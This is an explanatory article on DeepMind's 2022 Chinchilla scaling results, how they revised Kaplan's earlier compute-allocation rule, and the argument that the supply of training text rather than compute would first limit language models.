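# The 2022 Chinchilla results and the argument that text, not compute, would first limit language models

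## How training budgets were divided before 2022

A large language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Developers train it by running large amounts of text through a neural network and adjusting the network slightly after each batch. In March 2022 DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory in London, reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) that developers had been making these networks too large and training them on too little text. The results are known as Chinchilla, after the model the researchers trained to test them. Within months, bloggers and forecasters compared the new ratio of text to model size with estimates of how much public text exists, and some concluded that developers would run out of text before they ran out of computing power. That conclusion depends on how developers trade text against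 model size, and on how they had done so before 2022.

### Tokens, parameters and loss

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The number of tokens per word depends on the vocabulary and the text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports 1.4 tokens per word in its web text. *LaMDA* (2022) reports 2.81 trillion tokens from 1.56 trillion words for Google's dialogue model, or 1.8 per word. An estimate of the number of tokens on the web, if converted from a word count, can therefore vary by nearly 30% depending on which ratio is used.

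A model's size, written N, is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, including repeats. One full pass through a dataset is an epoch. Training for three epochs on a dataset of 100 billion tokens gives D = 300 billion, but only 100 billion tokens of distinct text.

Loss measures how badly a language model predicts text. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a lot of text. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 corresponds to giving the right token about one chance in seven. Lower is better, but the loss cannot reach zero because even a perfect predictor cannot be certain which word a writer will pick. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing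 NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) reports the loss of a 530-billion-parameter model during training. Most of the recorded drop came early, with the loss falling from 3.15 after the first billion tokens to 2.31 after roughly 12 billion, then to 1.85 after 270 billion.

### What a training run costs

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in a run, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations). For the models in question a short formula gives it closely enough:

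C ≈ 6 × N × D

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the Google DeepMind textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the six operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes two, one multiplication and one addition. To learn from the error, the training program then works backwards through the network and computes two sets of derivatives, one for the parameters and one for the signals passing between layers. Each set takes as many operations as the prediction, which adds four.

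The formula leaves out the compute used to compare tokens with one another. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) put this at usually under 10% of the total in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. They calculated GPT-3's training compute as 6 × 174.6 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. In *Estimation*, its guide to counting compute, the research group Epoch AI adds a factor for the number of epochs, because a repeated token takes the same amount of compute as a new one.

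Suppose a developer has a training budget of 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Then the number of parameters, N, times the number of training tokens, D, must equal 10²¹. The developer could train a model with 1 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, one with 10 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, or one with 100 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens. In practice, developers divided similar budgets quite differently. Brown and colleagues compared RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model with 355 million parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, with a small version of GPT-3 that had 2.7 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Both took between 4 and 5 × 10²¹ FLOP to train.

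A very small model soon stops improving however much text it gets, and a very large model trained on very little text has hardly begun to learn. The compute-optimal split lies between these extremes, where the loss is lowest.

### Kaplan's rule

Work by Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, guided how the field divided training budgets from 2020. They trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Loss followed power laws, meaning that each doubling of an input cut the loss by a fixed percentage. Doubling the parameters cut it by about 5% when text was ample, and doubling the text cut it by about 6% when the model was large.

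Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that as the compute budget C grows, model size N should grow as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens D as C^0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues restate this as a rule of thumb that with ten times the compute, the model should be 5.5 times as large and trained on 1.8 times as many tokens.

There is something odd here, which the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. If doubling the text helps slightly more than doubling the parameters, why spend nearly everything on parameters? The two results come from different experiments. The 6% figure describes a fixed dataset, with training continued until the loss on unseen text stopped falling. The allocation rule comes from a fit to the course of training when text is effectively unlimited:

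L = (N_c / N)^0.077 + (S_c / S)^0.76

Here L is the loss, S is the number of training steps, and N_c and S_c are fitted constants. Doubling the steps shrinks the second term by about 41%, while doubling the parameters shrinks the first by only 5%. The second term therefore soon becomes small, and after that only a larger model reduces the loss much. Larger models also needed fewer tokens to reach any given loss. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data" and concluded that a developer should stop training when the loss is still about 10% above its eventual value. They calculated that stopping there, rather than within 2% of that value, reaches the same loss with a model 2.7 times larger, about an eighth of the steps and 65% less compute.

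Under the exponents from Kaplan and colleagues, a thousandfold increase in compute calls for a model about 155 times larger but only 6.5 times more tokens. Starting from GPT-3, the result would be a model with 27 trillion parameters, trained on a little under 2 trillion tokens. Compute would have to grow about 5,000-fold before the need for text grew tenfold. The rule was wrong, in part because Kaplan and colleagues had used one learning-rate schedule for runs of different lengths, but nobody showed this until 2022.

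### Three hundred billion tokens

Hoffmann and colleagues listed the largest models of the period that use all their parameters on every token. The last column here gives each model's training tokens per parameter.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
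| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |

The models in this table vary almost fourfold in size, but all except LaMDA were trained on about the same amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute this to Kaplan's rule and the example of GPT-3, and the figure does seem to have become a convention. Brown and colleagues trained all eight sizes of GPT-3, including one with 125 million parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) did the same with all six Gopher models in *Scaling Language Models*.

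GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens were defensible under Kaplan's paper, whose two slightly different formulas for the best amount of text give somewhere between 150 and 340 billion tokens at GPT-3's compute. But later developers used even less text than the rule recommended. By the 6ND formula, MT-NLG took about 2.7 times GPT-3's compute. Scaling up from GPT-3 with Kaplan's exponents gives roughly 365 billion parameters and 390 billion tokens for that compute, but Microsoft and NVIDIA tripled GPT-3's parameters and used 10% fewer tokens. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021), by NVIDIA researchers and their co-authors, assumed 450 billion tokens for a planned run of a 1-trillion-parameter model, where the same calculation gives about 540 billion.

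### Why text looked plentiful

Developers already held far more text than they were using. Rae and colleagues wrote of "plentiful training data: the internet, books, articles, code, and other writing". Their own collection held about 2.35 trillion tokens, and they trained Gopher on 12.8% of it. Google trained LaMDA on 168 billion tokens, about 6% of the dataset it had assembled. Under Kaplan's rule, either collection held more than enough text for the thousandfold scale-up of GPT-3.

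The GPT-3 paper has the most direct statement on the point, and it needs some care. Brown and colleagues wrote that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, came to nearly a trillion words, enough to train their largest models "without ever updating on the same sequence twice". That is a statement about the raw archive. They judged its quality too low to use as it stood, and filtering took the portion they downloaded from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes, about 410 billion tokens. They then mixed in better sources and drew on those more heavily:

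| Source | Epochs | Share of training mix | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.4 | 3% | 3 billion |
| WebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 2.9 | 22% | 19 billion |
| Books1 | 1.9 | 8% | 12 billion |
| Common Crawl, filtered | 0.44 | 60% | 410 billion |
| Books2 | 0.43 | 8% | 55 billion |

About a third of GPT-3's training mix came from sources that the developers ran through more than once. The five sources together hold almost 500 billion tokens, and the run needed only 300 billion, so the repetition was a choice. Brown and colleagues accepted what they called "a small amount of overfitting" (learning the particular text instead of the language) in exchange for better material.

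Smith and colleagues made the same choice for MT-NLG. They trained on Wikipedia 3.2 times and on a collection of pages linked from Reddit 3.6 times, but used only about half of what remained of each of their two Common Crawl snapshots after filtering. Only about a quarter of the documents in the snapshots were in English and had any usable content, and a quality filter then discarded around 80% of the remaining text. Good text was therefore already scarce in 2020, but passable text was not. Developers could get more passable text by processing another snapshot, although only some of it would be new. In the two that Smith and colleagues used, 53% and 34% of documents came from web addresses absent from earlier snapshots.

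### Two senses of "limit"

The claim that text would limit language models can mean two things, and they have very different consequences.

A limit on text can mean that text is scarce. The compute-optimal split calls for more text than the developer can get, so the developer settles for a worse split, perhaps training a larger model on the same text or training for several epochs. Progress continues, but each improvement takes more compute than it would have with ample text.

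Or it can mean that text is a hard ceiling: with the text available, no amount of extra compute lowers the loss any further.

Scarcity can turn into a ceiling by degrees, as another of Kaplan's formulas illustrates. It gives the loss for a model of N parameters and a dataset of D tokens, with training stopped once the loss on unseen text no longer falls. Hold the dataset at 300 billion tokens. With the constants that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, a model of GPT-3's size reaches a loss of 1.66. One ten times larger reaches 1.56, and one a hundred times larger 1.53. An infinitely large model would reach 1.52. Had the text grown tenfold along with the model at the first step, the loss would have been 1.36. The first tenfold increase still buys something, then, though much less than it would with more text, and the second buys almost nothing. (The formula rests on models of at most 1.5 billion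 parameters, so these values are an illustration and not a forecast.)

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their own rule led towards a point where text would limit models. If training text grows only as C^0.27, where C is compute, the predicted loss eventually falls below the lowest loss possible with that much text. Their scaling laws therefore had to fail by that point, which they placed near 1 trillion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, at roughly three times the compute later used for GPT-3. They warned that these figures could be off by a factor of ten either way. They also speculated that models at that point would have extracted all the reliable information in natural language, in which case collecting more text would not lift the limit.

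Published figures do not always distinguish the two senses. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* estimates that developers will have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030, counting images, video and audio as well as text, and converts this into a largest possible training run of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. The conversion has to assume some ratio of tokens to parameters, because 6ND has no maximum for a given D when N can always grow. A developer who abandons that ratio can use more compute than the stated maximum, for a smaller return.

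## What DeepMind found, and how much text its rule required

Hoffmann and colleagues asked which combination of model size and training tokens gives the lowest loss for a fixed compute budget, a question Kaplan and colleagues had tried to answer in 2020. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. The text came from MassiveText, the collection DeepMind had assembled for Gopher. Most of the models had more than 500 million parameters, while many of Kaplan's had fewer than 100 million.

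The learning rate sets how far the training program adjusts the parameters after each batch. Developers have to fix its schedule in advance. They usually raise the rate from near zero during a short warm-up and then lower it gradually, often along a cosine curve, so that the model settles as the run ends. Hoffmann and colleagues found that if the schedule is more than about 25% longer than the run, the final loss is noticeably worse, because the run stops while the learning rate is still too high. They therefore matched the schedule to the length of each run.

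### Three ways to find the best split

For the training-curve method, Hoffmann and colleagues trained models from 70 million to 10 billion parameters. They trained each size four times, on schedules whose lengths spanned a factor of 16, and recorded the loss throughout. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss and took its model size and the number of tokens it had processed so far as the best split for that much compute. Each of these runs was in the last 15% of its schedule at that point. They fitted power laws to the results and found that the best model size and token count both grow as C^0.50, where C is compute.

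The fixed-budget method is more direct. Hoffmann and colleagues chose nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models of many sizes at each budget. For each budget, they fitted a parabola to the final losses plotted against model size and took its lowest point as the best size. They then fitted power laws through the nine lowest points, which gave exponents of 0.49 for model size and 0.51 for tokens.

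This second method became popular. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, list Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon among its users. They also show that it is biased. The valley is lopsided unless the size and text exponents are equal, so the lowest point of the fitted parabola misses the real one. For valleys of the shape DeepMind reported, the bias is small, about 4% when the models range from a sixteenth of the best size to sixteen times it, and 0.3% when they range from half to double.

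The parametric fit describes all the runs with one formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. A/N^α is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss due to its limited training. Hoffmann and colleagues adjusted the five constants until the formula matched the losses they had measured, using a criterion that gives little weight to outliers. They obtained E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

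### Deriving the optimum from the formula

The formula gives the best split with a little calculus. Training compute is C = 6ND, so D = C/(6N), and for a fixed budget the loss depends on N alone:

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

A larger N shrinks the second term and enlarges the third. At the lowest point the two effects cancel, so the derivative with respect to N is zero. Multiplying that derivative by N and putting D back in gives the condition

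α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

In other words, moving 1% more of the budget's weight from tokens to parameters would save exactly as much loss on one side as it cost on the other. Solving for N and D gives

N_opt = G × (C/6)^a and D_opt = (1/G) × (C/6)^b

where a = β/(α + β), b = α/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β)).

If α and β were equal, both exponents would be 0.5, and size and text would grow at the same rate. In DeepMind's fit, β is a little smaller than α, so the text term shrinks more slowly and text has to grow faster than size to keep the two terms in balance. The exponents are 0.46 for size and 0.54 for text.

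*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) gives DeepMind's constants to more decimal places (E = 1.693, α = 0.3392, β = 0.2849). With these constants, the formula predicts that the best model for Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP has 40 billion parameters and is trained on 2.4 trillion tokens. The next table compares that model with Gopher and Chinchilla.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss due to size | Loss due to text | Predicted loss |
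|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.053 | 0.221 | 1.967 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.920 |
| Optimum of the fit | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 0.103 | 0.122 | 1.918 |

For Gopher, the text term is four times the size term, so DeepMind had a lot to gain by shifting compute from parameters to tokens. But in the last two rows, the optimum uses 70% more text than Chinchilla and improves the predicted loss by only 0.002. A developer can therefore miss the ideal amount of text by a wide margin with little effect on the loss. Czech and colleagues found the same with Meta's published data for Llama 3. Their fixed-budget fit gave about 60% more tokens than a direct fit of the formula to the same data, but the error would waste only 6.5% of the training compute.

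DeepMind's formula adds the size term and the text term as if neither affected the other, a weakness that matters when text is scarce. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested the formula at Meta on 404 published training runs and a set of their own. It predicted loss well when size and text were roughly in balance, but was off by several percent when a model had far too much or far too little text for its size. They proposed raising the sum of the two terms to a power k before adding E, which cut the errors on held-out runs by a factor of 1.5 to 3 in most tests. The algebra of the optimum stays the same, since whatever minimises the sum also minimises its power. But the fitted constants change, and when the two versions are extrapolated to the compute of the largest current models, their best ratios of tokens to parameters differ a hundredfold.

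### What the three methods agree on

| Method | Exponent for model size | Exponent for tokens | Best model for Gopher's budget | Tokens for that model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 67 billion parameters | 1.5 trillion |
| Fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 | 63 billion parameters | 1.4 trillion |
| Parametric fit | 0.46 | 0.54 | 40 billion parameters | 2.4 trillion |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 | | |

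The parametric fit gave a different result from the other methods, and researchers at Epoch AI later found an error in it. Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed the difference to the fit giving more weight to high-compute runs, where the best model size seemed to grow a little more slowly than at low compute.

The exponent for model size from the fixed-budget method has the widest uncertainty, from 0.46 to 0.53, but the whole range is well below Kaplan's 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the fixed-budget experiment on two other bodies of text and got 0.50 for C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and 0.53 for computer code from GitHub. They also tested Kaplan's rule directly against the training-curve method at 10²¹ FLOP, where the rule gave an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters and the training-curve method gave 2.86 billion. They trained one model close to each size, and the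 smaller one finished with the lower loss.

Later work has mostly supported the equal split. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) reports that the best model size grows as the square root of compute, both in DeepMind's runs and in the 404 published runs that Videau and colleagues used.

### Why Kaplan's rule was different

Hoffmann and colleagues gave two reasons why their exponents differed so much from those Kaplan and colleagues found in the same kind of experiment. Kaplan and colleagues had used one learning-rate schedule, set for about 130 billion tokens, and had treated the losses partway through it as the results of shorter runs. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the losses were worse than those of runs planned to end there, and short training looked less effective than it was. Kaplan's group also used mostly small models, and because the relation between compute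 and the best model size bends slightly, a line fitted to small models has the wrong slope for large ones.

The explanation based on learning-rate schedules caught on, but the evidence for it was thin. Hoffmann and colleagues had shown that a badly matched schedule raises the loss, but not that it changes the best split of compute between model size and training data. Two groups looked into this in 2024.

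Pearce and Song found that most of the difference between the two results came from how Kaplan and colleagues had counted parameters. A language model has an embedding table, which turns each token in the vocabulary into a list of numbers. Kaplan and colleagues left the table's parameters out of both model size and compute, while DeepMind included them. The choice hardly matters for a model the size of GPT-3, because the table holds well under 1% of the parameters. But in a model with 10 million other parameters, the table adds about 10 million more.

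To test whether this was enough to explain the gap, Pearce and Song used DeepMind's formula to generate artificial training curves for 20 models in Kaplan's size range. They then counted parameters as Kaplan had and fitted the exponent again. It was 0.74 with DeepMind's constants and 0.78 with Epoch AI's corrected ones, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Switching from Kaplan's kind of schedule to DeepMind's made much less difference. It raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas DeepMind's explanation predicts a fall.

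Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) did the experiment on a larger scale in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. Their over 900 training runs used models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and two web datasets, RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2. They first reproduced Kaplan's result and then changed one thing at a time. The table gives the exponent for model size after each step.

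| Step | RefinedWeb | OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Lower the learning rate over the length of each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 | 0.52 |

(The starting point is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first measured 0.88 and then adjusted it to allow for their large batches. Porian and colleagues reproduced the adjusted figure too, at 0.72.)

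The last layer turns the model's internal signals into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates the compute of the largest models in this experiment by about 10% and that of the smallest by about 90%. Small models then appear smaller and appear to use less compute than they do, and the best model size appears to grow faster with compute than it does.

The warm-up also distorted the results for small models. Kaplan and colleagues had raised the learning rate over the first 1.57 billion tokens of every run. For the smallest models, the best run was no longer than the warm-up, so they had to train past the point where they should have stopped just to finish it. Small compute budgets therefore seemed to need more text than they did, which made the need for text seem to grow too slowly as budgets increased.

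Batch size had a similar effect. Kaplan's batches held about half a million tokens, so small models trained for the best length were adjusted only a few hundred times. Porian and colleagues closed the rest of the gap by giving small models smaller batches and suitable learning rates.

Lowering the learning rate on a matched schedule moved the exponent by only 0.03, and the final correction brought it to 0.50 without any lowering. DeepMind was right to suspect the schedule, but the problem was the warm-up at the start, and the decline afterwards contributed very little. How much of the gap each cause explains probably depends on the order of the corrections, and Pearce and Song weigh the causes differently from Porian and colleagues. Pearce and Song did not identify the warm-up problem, and their training runs used about a thousand times less compute than those of Porian and colleagues.

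All of these errors shrink as models grow. The embedding table and last layer become negligible, the fixed warm-up becomes short relative to the run, and the choice of batch size matters less. Kaplan's exponents therefore described small models trained in a particular way fairly well, but they were no reason to expect that models with hundreds of billions of parameters could keep growing with only slow increases in training text. However, Porian and colleagues also worked with small models, and the evidence at large scale still comes mainly from DeepMind.

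### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind tested its prediction by training a model with Gopher's compute budget. The three methods put the best model size between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues chose the upper end, partly because of the dataset. A model with 40 billion parameters would have needed about 2.4 trillion tokens, roughly everything in MassiveText. The model they trained, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and used 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with Gopher's 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens.

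| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions, five examples given) | 24.5% | 31.5% |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common errors, no examples) | 29.5% | 43.6% |
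| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.2% | 80.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

On MMLU, Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 subjects, worse in four and equally well in two. It also passed the 63.4% that competitive forecasters had expected the best model to score in June 2023, more than a year later. On BIG-bench, it did worse than Gopher on only four of the 62 tasks. It beat the much larger MT-NLG on LAMBADA and on all but one of the common-sense tests for which both models have results. Because Chinchilla is a quarter of Gopher's size, it also uses far less compute and memory for each query.

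Chinchilla's gains are largest on tests of reading comprehension and broad knowledge, and small on tests of common sense. Hoffmann and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted text in the Pile, a public collection from many sources, and Chinchilla did better on every part. They put less weight on this result because a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have seen some of the test material.

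Chinchilla differed from Gopher in more than its size and amount of training text. It also used a newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), a slightly different tokenizer and a somewhat different mix of text, and it stored its parameters more precisely during training. In a trial with a 680-million-parameter model, the newer optimiser and more precise storage together gave a clearly lower loss than Gopher's set-up, so some of Chinchilla's lead came from better engineering. How much is unknown, because nobody has published a version of Gopher with the newer set-up and the old split between parameters and text. But the optimiser alone is unlikely to explain a lead of 7.6 points on MMLU with a quarter of the parameters.

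Google's larger PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters and 768 billion training tokens, soon outperformed Chinchilla on a range of tasks, as DeepMind's formula would have predicted. It used about five times the compute. In an April 2022 blog post, *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues calculated that the best use of PaLM's budget would have been 140 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens. Developers could still improve a model by making it very large, but this was an inefficient use of compute.

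### Twenty tokens per parameter

When size and text grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays fixed. In the training-curve method, that ratio is between 20 and 22 tokens per parameter at every scale, and Chinchilla has exactly 20. Most people took 20 tokens per parameter from the paper as a rule of thumb. If the number of tokens D is 20 times the number of parameters N, then training compute C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so the best number of parameters is the square root of C/120 and the best number of tokens is 20 times that.

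For GPT-3's compute of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, DeepMind's rule gives 51 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, more than three times the text OpenAI used. With a thousand times more compute, both figures rise about 32-fold, to 1.6 trillion parameters and 32 trillion tokens, compared with a little under 2 trillion tokens under Kaplan's exponents. A shortage could also arrive much sooner, because the need for text grows tenfold with a hundredfold increase in compute, rather than the 5,000-fold increase implied by Kaplan's exponents.

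The ratio has held up well on DeepMind's own data. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper differed by up to 15% from those implied by the model designs it listed. They refitted the formula with three different sets of counts, and the best ratio stayed close to 20 tokens per parameter each time.

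The rule is less certain to hold for all language models. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) reports that the best number of tokens per parameter changes with the tokenizer, while the best number of bytes of text per parameter hardly changes. A tokenizer that packs more text into each token needs fewer tokens to cover the same material. The training text also seems to matter. On two newer web collections, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found a best ratio of about 10 to 12 tokens per parameter.

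### How much text large models would need

Hoffmann and colleagues used each of their methods to calculate how many tokens a model of a given size would need to be compute-optimal. The compute figures here come from the training-curve method and are given as multiples of the compute used to train Gopher.

| Parameters | Compute (Gopher = 1) | Tokens: training curves | Tokens: fixed budgets | Tokens: parametric fit |
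|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1/4,761 | 20.2 billion | 20.0 billion | 27.1 billion |
| 10 billion | 1/46 | 205.1 billion | 219.5 billion | 410.1 billion |
| 67 billion | 1 | 1.5 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 4.1 trillion |
| 175 billion | 6.7 | 3.7 trillion | 4.3 trillion | 12.0 trillion |
| 280 billion | 17.2 | 5.9 trillion | 7.1 trillion | 20.1 trillion |
| 520 billion | 59.5 | 11.0 trillion | 13.4 trillion | 43.5 trillion |
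| 1 trillion | 221 | 21.2 trillion | 26.5 trillion | 94.1 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 22,516 | 216.2 trillion | 292.0 trillion | 1,425.5 trillion |

The paper's main table lists the training-curve estimates of how much text a model should train on. It lists 3.7 trillion tokens for a model of GPT-3's size, about 12 times what OpenAI used, and 5.9 trillion for one of Gopher's size, about 20 times what DeepMind used. For a model with a trillion parameters, it lists 21.2 trillion.

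The text of the paper's March 2022 version gives 4.2 trillion tokens for 175 billion parameters and 6.8 trillion for 280 billion, but its table gives 3.7 and 5.9 trillion. The higher figures lie between those from the training-curve and fixed-budget methods, and may be left over from an earlier fit. The version that Hoffmann and colleagues published at NeurIPS later that year leaves out the higher figures and keeps the table, so the table's figures are the ones to use.

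For a model with a trillion parameters, the parametric fit gives over four times as many tokens as the training-curve method. Part of that difference comes from comparing models of equal size. Developers normally start with a compute budget rather than a model size, and the parametric fit gives a smaller model for the same budget. With roughly the same compute, the training-curve method gives a trillion parameters and 21.2 trillion tokens, while the parametric fit gives 520 billion parameters and 43.5 trillion tokens. At equal compute, the token counts therefore differ by a factor of two, which is still a large gap for a forecast of when text will run out, and the gap widens as compute grows.

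The table's token counts also assume that a developer has enough compute to train each model properly. For a model with a trillion parameters, that meant 221 times Gopher's compute budget, which nobody had in 2022, and Hoffmann and colleagues thought such a model unlikely to be the best choice for some time. A developer with ten times Gopher's compute would have wanted about 4.6 trillion tokens, roughly three times as many as Chinchilla was trained on.

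### Limits of the experiments

Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged several limits. They had only two comparable runs at large scale, Chinchilla and Gopher, and none in between to show whether performance peaks where their methods predict. The largest of the nine fixed budgets was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Gopher's budget is about 190 times that, and the budget for a trillion-parameter model is over 40,000 times that. Chinchilla's results support extrapolating to Gopher's budget, but no experiment in the paper supports extrapolating to a trillion parameters.

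They also assumed that the best model size follows a power law, which would be a straight line on a logarithmic plot, but their data curve slightly. When they fitted separate lines to the low, middle and high thirds of their compute range, the slopes differed. The curve suggests that the best models at high compute are smaller than the power law predicts. If so, those models would need more text than the main table lists for the same compute.

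All the runs behind the scaling laws used less than one epoch of data, so every token was in effect new. The experiments therefore did not test whether a second pass over the same text is worth as much as fresh text. Chinchilla's own training did repeat some text. Its 1.4 trillion tokens included 1.24 passes over MassiveText's main web collection and 3.4 over Wikipedia, but only about a fifth of the news articles and an eighth of the code. MassiveText as a whole held more than enough text, so DeepMind repeated the web and Wikipedia text by choice, as OpenAI had done with sources for GPT-3.

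A compute-optimal model of GPT-3's size would need 3.7 trillion tokens, more than the roughly 2.35 trillion in MassiveText. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that the projected need was "far beyond what is currently used to train large models" and called for more work on collecting datasets. They speculated that larger datasets would help only if the text was high quality. They estimated how much text models would need, but not how much people have written, how much of that is public, or how fast the total grows.

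## The case made in blog posts that text would run out first

Other writers soon compared the amount of text that DeepMind's rule called for with the amount that exists. In April the newsletter Import AI (2022) predicted that the result would change how most developers train large models, and quoted the paper's call for larger and better datasets. In July the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist published a widely read post, "chinchilla's wild implications". According to *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), the post argued that training data would soon become a bottleneck for large language models. In September *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?* (Cleo Nardo, 2022) gave dates for this bottleneck.

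"Running out" here means that text becomes scarce, not that training uses it up. At its strongest, the argument goes like this:

1. The compute-optimal number of training tokens grows with roughly the square root of training compute.
2. Training compute is growing several-fold every year or two.
3. The stock of text good enough for training is finite and grows by a few percent a year.
4. The need for text will therefore overtake the stock within years, and from then on text, rather than compute, will be the scarce input.

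### How fast the need for text grows

DeepMind's experiments support the premise that the text needed for compute-optimal training grows with the square root of compute, at least up to Gopher's compute budget. On that premise, the need for text takes twice as long to double as compute does.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) was the standard source on compute growth in 2022. The researchers estimated the training compute of 123 notable AI systems and found that it had doubled about every six months since 2010. Training compute for a separate group of very large systems, starting with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo in late 2015, doubled about every ten months, though that figure rests on only 16 systems. Nardo's fit for language models gave faster growth than either. The table converts these rates into growth in the need for text, assuming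 that this need grows exactly as the square root of compute.

| Growth rate taken from | Compute, growth per year | Text needed, growth per year | Years until the need is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues, most systems | 4.3× | 2.1× | 3.2 |
| Sevilla and colleagues, largest systems | 2.3× | 1.5× | 5.5 |
| Nardo, language models | 6.8× | 2.6× | 2.4 |

The stock of text grows far more slowly than even the lowest rate in the table, about 50% a year. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) assumed that the stock of high-quality text, such as books, papers and code, grows 4% a year.

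The premise about compute was arguably the weakest in 2022. Epoch AI pointed out that year that spending on training cannot grow much faster than the economy for many years, and Sevilla and colleagues cited a report in which Lohn and Musser expected cost, chip supply and engineering problems to slow the trend. If compute had stalled early enough, the need for text would have stalled too, and text would never have become the limit. But compute did not stall. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimated that training compute for leading language models was growing fivefold a year, which by the square-root rule more than doubles the need for text annually.

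### The estimate of 3.2 trillion tokens

The argument also depends on how much text exists. Nardo used nostalgebraist's estimate of 3.2 trillion tokens for all publicly available text. Villalobos and colleagues describe nostalgebraist's post as a claim about high-quality training data, a narrower category. The difference matters because developers were discarding most of the web text they downloaded, so a shortage of good text might only mean that they had to filter less strictly, or better.

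The estimate of 3.2 trillion tokens for all public text looks too low even based on what developers had published by then. DeepMind's MassiveText held about 2.35 trillion tokens, and Google's dataset for LaMDA held 2.81 trillion. Unless the two overlapped heavily, together they already exceeded the estimate, though the sum is rough because the companies used different tokenizers. Epoch AI reports that developers now train the largest models on tens of trillions of words, well above the estimate.

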